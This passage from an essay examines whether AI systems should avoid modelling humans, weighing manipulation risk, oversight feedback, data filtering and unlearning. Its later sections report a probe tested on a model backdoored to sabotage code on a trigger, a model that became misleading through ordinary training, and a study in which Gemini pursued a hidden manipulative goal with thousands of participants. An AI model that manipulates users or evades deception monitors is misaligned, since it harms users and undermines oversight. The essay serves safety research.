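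This version avoids the police example, because anyone can read a simple statistical model in full. Research on chat models also gives it some support. Researchers can read and rewrite a chat model's estimate of its user, but the same estimate could guide either a helpful reply or a misleading one, and they can tell which only by finding out what the model does with it. Still, Garrabrant's rule is useful only for a system that can do its job without thinking about people, which a chatbot can't do.

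### Reversed values, threats and simulated people

Bugs could also cause harm without manipulation. Suppose developers mean to give an AI a limited task, but a mistake makes it pursue some objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer the objective to be something abstract, such as solving puzzles. If the objective is closely connected to human preferences, a further mistake, such as a reversed sign, could make the AI pursue what people least want.

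Something like this has happened on a small scale. When OpenAI was training a version of GPT-2 on human ratings, a bug reversed the reward. OpenAI had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only such text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

This sort of accident requires a component, such as a reward model, that scores outcomes by human standards and could be connected the wrong way round by mistake. It doesn't require a model of any individual. Kumar and Garrabrant's other example, threats, requires a system that cares about human values. Someone could then control the system by threatening to harm what people value. An AI that only tracked how much a customer understood about cameras would not be open to such threats.

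Two further arguments depend on much more detailed models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of morally important beings inside a computer, such as simulated people who can suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant, who borrow the term, think a system that models humans is more likely to create such beings by accident. According to Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, an efficient model of a person need not have experiences like that person's. The harm arises if the model is itself a person, even a different one from the person it represents. Neither the note "beginner" nor a list of 128 numbers summarising a user's traits is a person.

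The last argument is that people pursue goals, so a system that predicts them may develop parts that pursue goals of their own. For example, to predict what a good planner will do, the system might search through possible planners and run the one that fits best. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this risk only slightly. The argument requires a process that really plans, which is less than a simulated person but more than a record of what someone is like or believes.

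Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a similar proposal that allows for these differences. A behaviourist genie is an AI that can model minds only in approved ways. The approved models would have to be too simple to be conscious. The AI might have a more detailed model of what its programmers intend, but not one good enough to manipulate them. Treating these as separate limits is sensible, but the second would be hard to set because the AI might need to know what a programmer has overlooked to follow her instructions properly. A comment on the article makes the more basic objection that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

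### Oversight teaches a system about its overseers

Shah's main objection to the proposal is that it would rule out much of human oversight. In many plans for safe AI, people judge both a system's answers and how it reached them, and the system learns about people from their judgements. Without such feedback, developers would have to let the system discover its own ways of reasoning, which might be strange and hard to check.

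Shah and Garrabrant agreed on quite a lot. Shah thinks that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. Sales and marketing require a lot of modelling, while physics and engineering require little, and he would like developers to steer AI towards work like physics and engineering. During the conversation, he came to accept that feedback on reasoning would teach a system about people even if its task was physics. He suggested that the feedback might increase such a system's information about people tenfold, though he said he had made up the number. It would make almost no difference to a marketing system, which would have to learn about people anyway.

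Garrabrant and Shah continued to disagree about whether oversight could prevent manipulation. Garrabrant was pessimistic and wanted researchers to explore both approaches because their risks were so different. Shah was more hopeful about oversight and thought that a plan without human models was far less likely to work. Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded part of Shah's point in 2019, when they said it was unclear how to get a good future out of a system that could, say, prove theorems but knew nothing about what people want. Even the transit problem conveys information about people, because people will ride the trains.

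Shah's objection is strongest if avoiding human models means keeping out all information about people, because every human judgement conveys some. It is weaker if developers only want to avoid separable models of individuals. They could keep the feedback but hide who gave it, which would make the system less likely to learn to tell reviewers apart. This wouldn't solve the audit problem, since the system would still learn what reviewers in general approve of.

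### Learning to manipulate afresh

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that removing a system's ability to manipulate people would work for long. Suppose engineers built an AI with a separate part for manipulating people and switched that part off. If the AI could teach itself new skills, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet, it could teach itself to manipulate people too. It would have a reason to, because influencing people helps with almost any goal.

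Shah made a similar point about AI that works only on science. If such a system were somewhat more capable than people, it might be safe because it had too little information about them to deceive them. But a vastly more capable system that sought more resources could learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant saw such systems as a way to get through an early stage and didn't want to rely on them forever.

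An AI can't learn about people without evidence. However clever it is, it can't work out what an engineer believes about a tunnel survey if it has only ever seen simulated physics. Partly for this reason, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. The AI could still learn about people once it began exchanging messages with them, so developers would also have to restrict what it observed after training.

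Byrnes thinks working on the AI's goals is more promising. Developers would build a detector for thoughts about manipulating people, and the AI would drop any thought that set it off. He expects that they could build a detector that works most of the time, but perhaps not always. Carroll and colleagues describe another option, which is to train a system as though its outputs had no effect on certain things about its users, such as their beliefs or moods. The system could still have information about these things, but training would not reward it for changing them.

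### What developers would have to remove

The proposal would require very different things of developers depending on what they took a human model to be.

| Meaning of "human model" | What developers would have to remove | How they could test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information shared with human judgement | Human approval, from training and from the choice between versions, and almost all human text | Compare reviewers' verdicts with a measure that played no part in training, such as a traffic simulation |
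| Ability to predict people's mistakes | Knowledge of human psychology, in whatever form | Check whether the system can predict what people will overlook, and act on its predictions |
| Separable partner model | The state that represents the user | Edit the state and see whether several behaviours change |
| Detailed simulation of a person | Any process that reproduces a person's thinking closely enough to matter morally | No reliable test exists |

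The first two rows are especially demanding for language models because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Developers can filter out a narrow subject, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They listed technical terms and, in their stricter version, removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. Models trained on the rest did poorly on the subject, but their other abilities did not suffer. It was also hard to teach them the missing biology afterwards, using up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

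Human psychology has no comparable list of terms. A recipe shows what its writer expected cooks to know, and a complaint shows what annoyed somebody. Arbital points out that even reading a toaster oven's instructions requires working out what their writer meant. If developers removed every document that revealed something about people, they would have almost nothing left. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when someone supplied it in the prompt, and a chatbot's users supply information about themselves all the time.

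Removing knowledge after training is harder still. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier research that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in its main training. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a few hundred steps of further training can bring back abilities that developers thought they had suppressed.

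The attempt can also damage other abilities. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identified a very small share of language models' parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that strongly affected the models' scores on theory-of-mind tests. Disturbing these parameters also made the models worse at understanding language. A model may use some of the same parameters to work out what a character believes and what a sentence means.

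Another method is better suited to removing a separable model. During training, developers confine what an AI system learns about a chosen subject to a small group of its parameters, then delete these before release. They can also keep an intact copy for trusted users. *DETER* (2026) reports that one such technique, SGTM, withstands attempts to retrain the system and can work better than filtering when the training data is imperfectly labelled. That would help with psychology, because it is hard to say which text is about people. But researchers developed these techniques for knowledge with dangerous uses, such as parts of biology, whereas a chatbot uses knowledge about people in almost every reply.

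### Keeping the model and inspecting it

If a chat model has a separable model of its user, developers might do better to keep that user model and inspect it. They could check, for example, whether it represents the user as gullible. If the same information were spread across thousands of habits, they would have no single place to look. Deleting the user model could make inspection harder, because the chat model might relearn the same information in a less accessible form if later training still rewarded it for adapting to its users.

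But inspecting what a system believes about a user doesn't tell developers what it will do with that belief. Misleading habits may also leave nothing for a deception detector to find. Wen and colleagues tested a kind of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a different model, one deliberately trained to sabotage its code when it saw a certain trigger. There, the probe had spotted nearly all the flawed programs. On their own model, which had become more misleading as a side effect of ordinary training, it did little better than guessing. The two models may have worked differently inside, and the second may not have represented its programs as deceptive.

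Developers worried about habits therefore have to test behaviour too, and one measure of behaviour is not enough. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, money or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read information cards instead. The researchers counted the model's manipulative tactics and measured how far people changed their beliefs and choices. Using more of these tactics did not consistently make the model more successful, and the results differed between topics and between countries. A model that rarely uses recognisable tactics could therefore still strongly influence people, and a model that seems harmless when discussing health may not be when discussing money.
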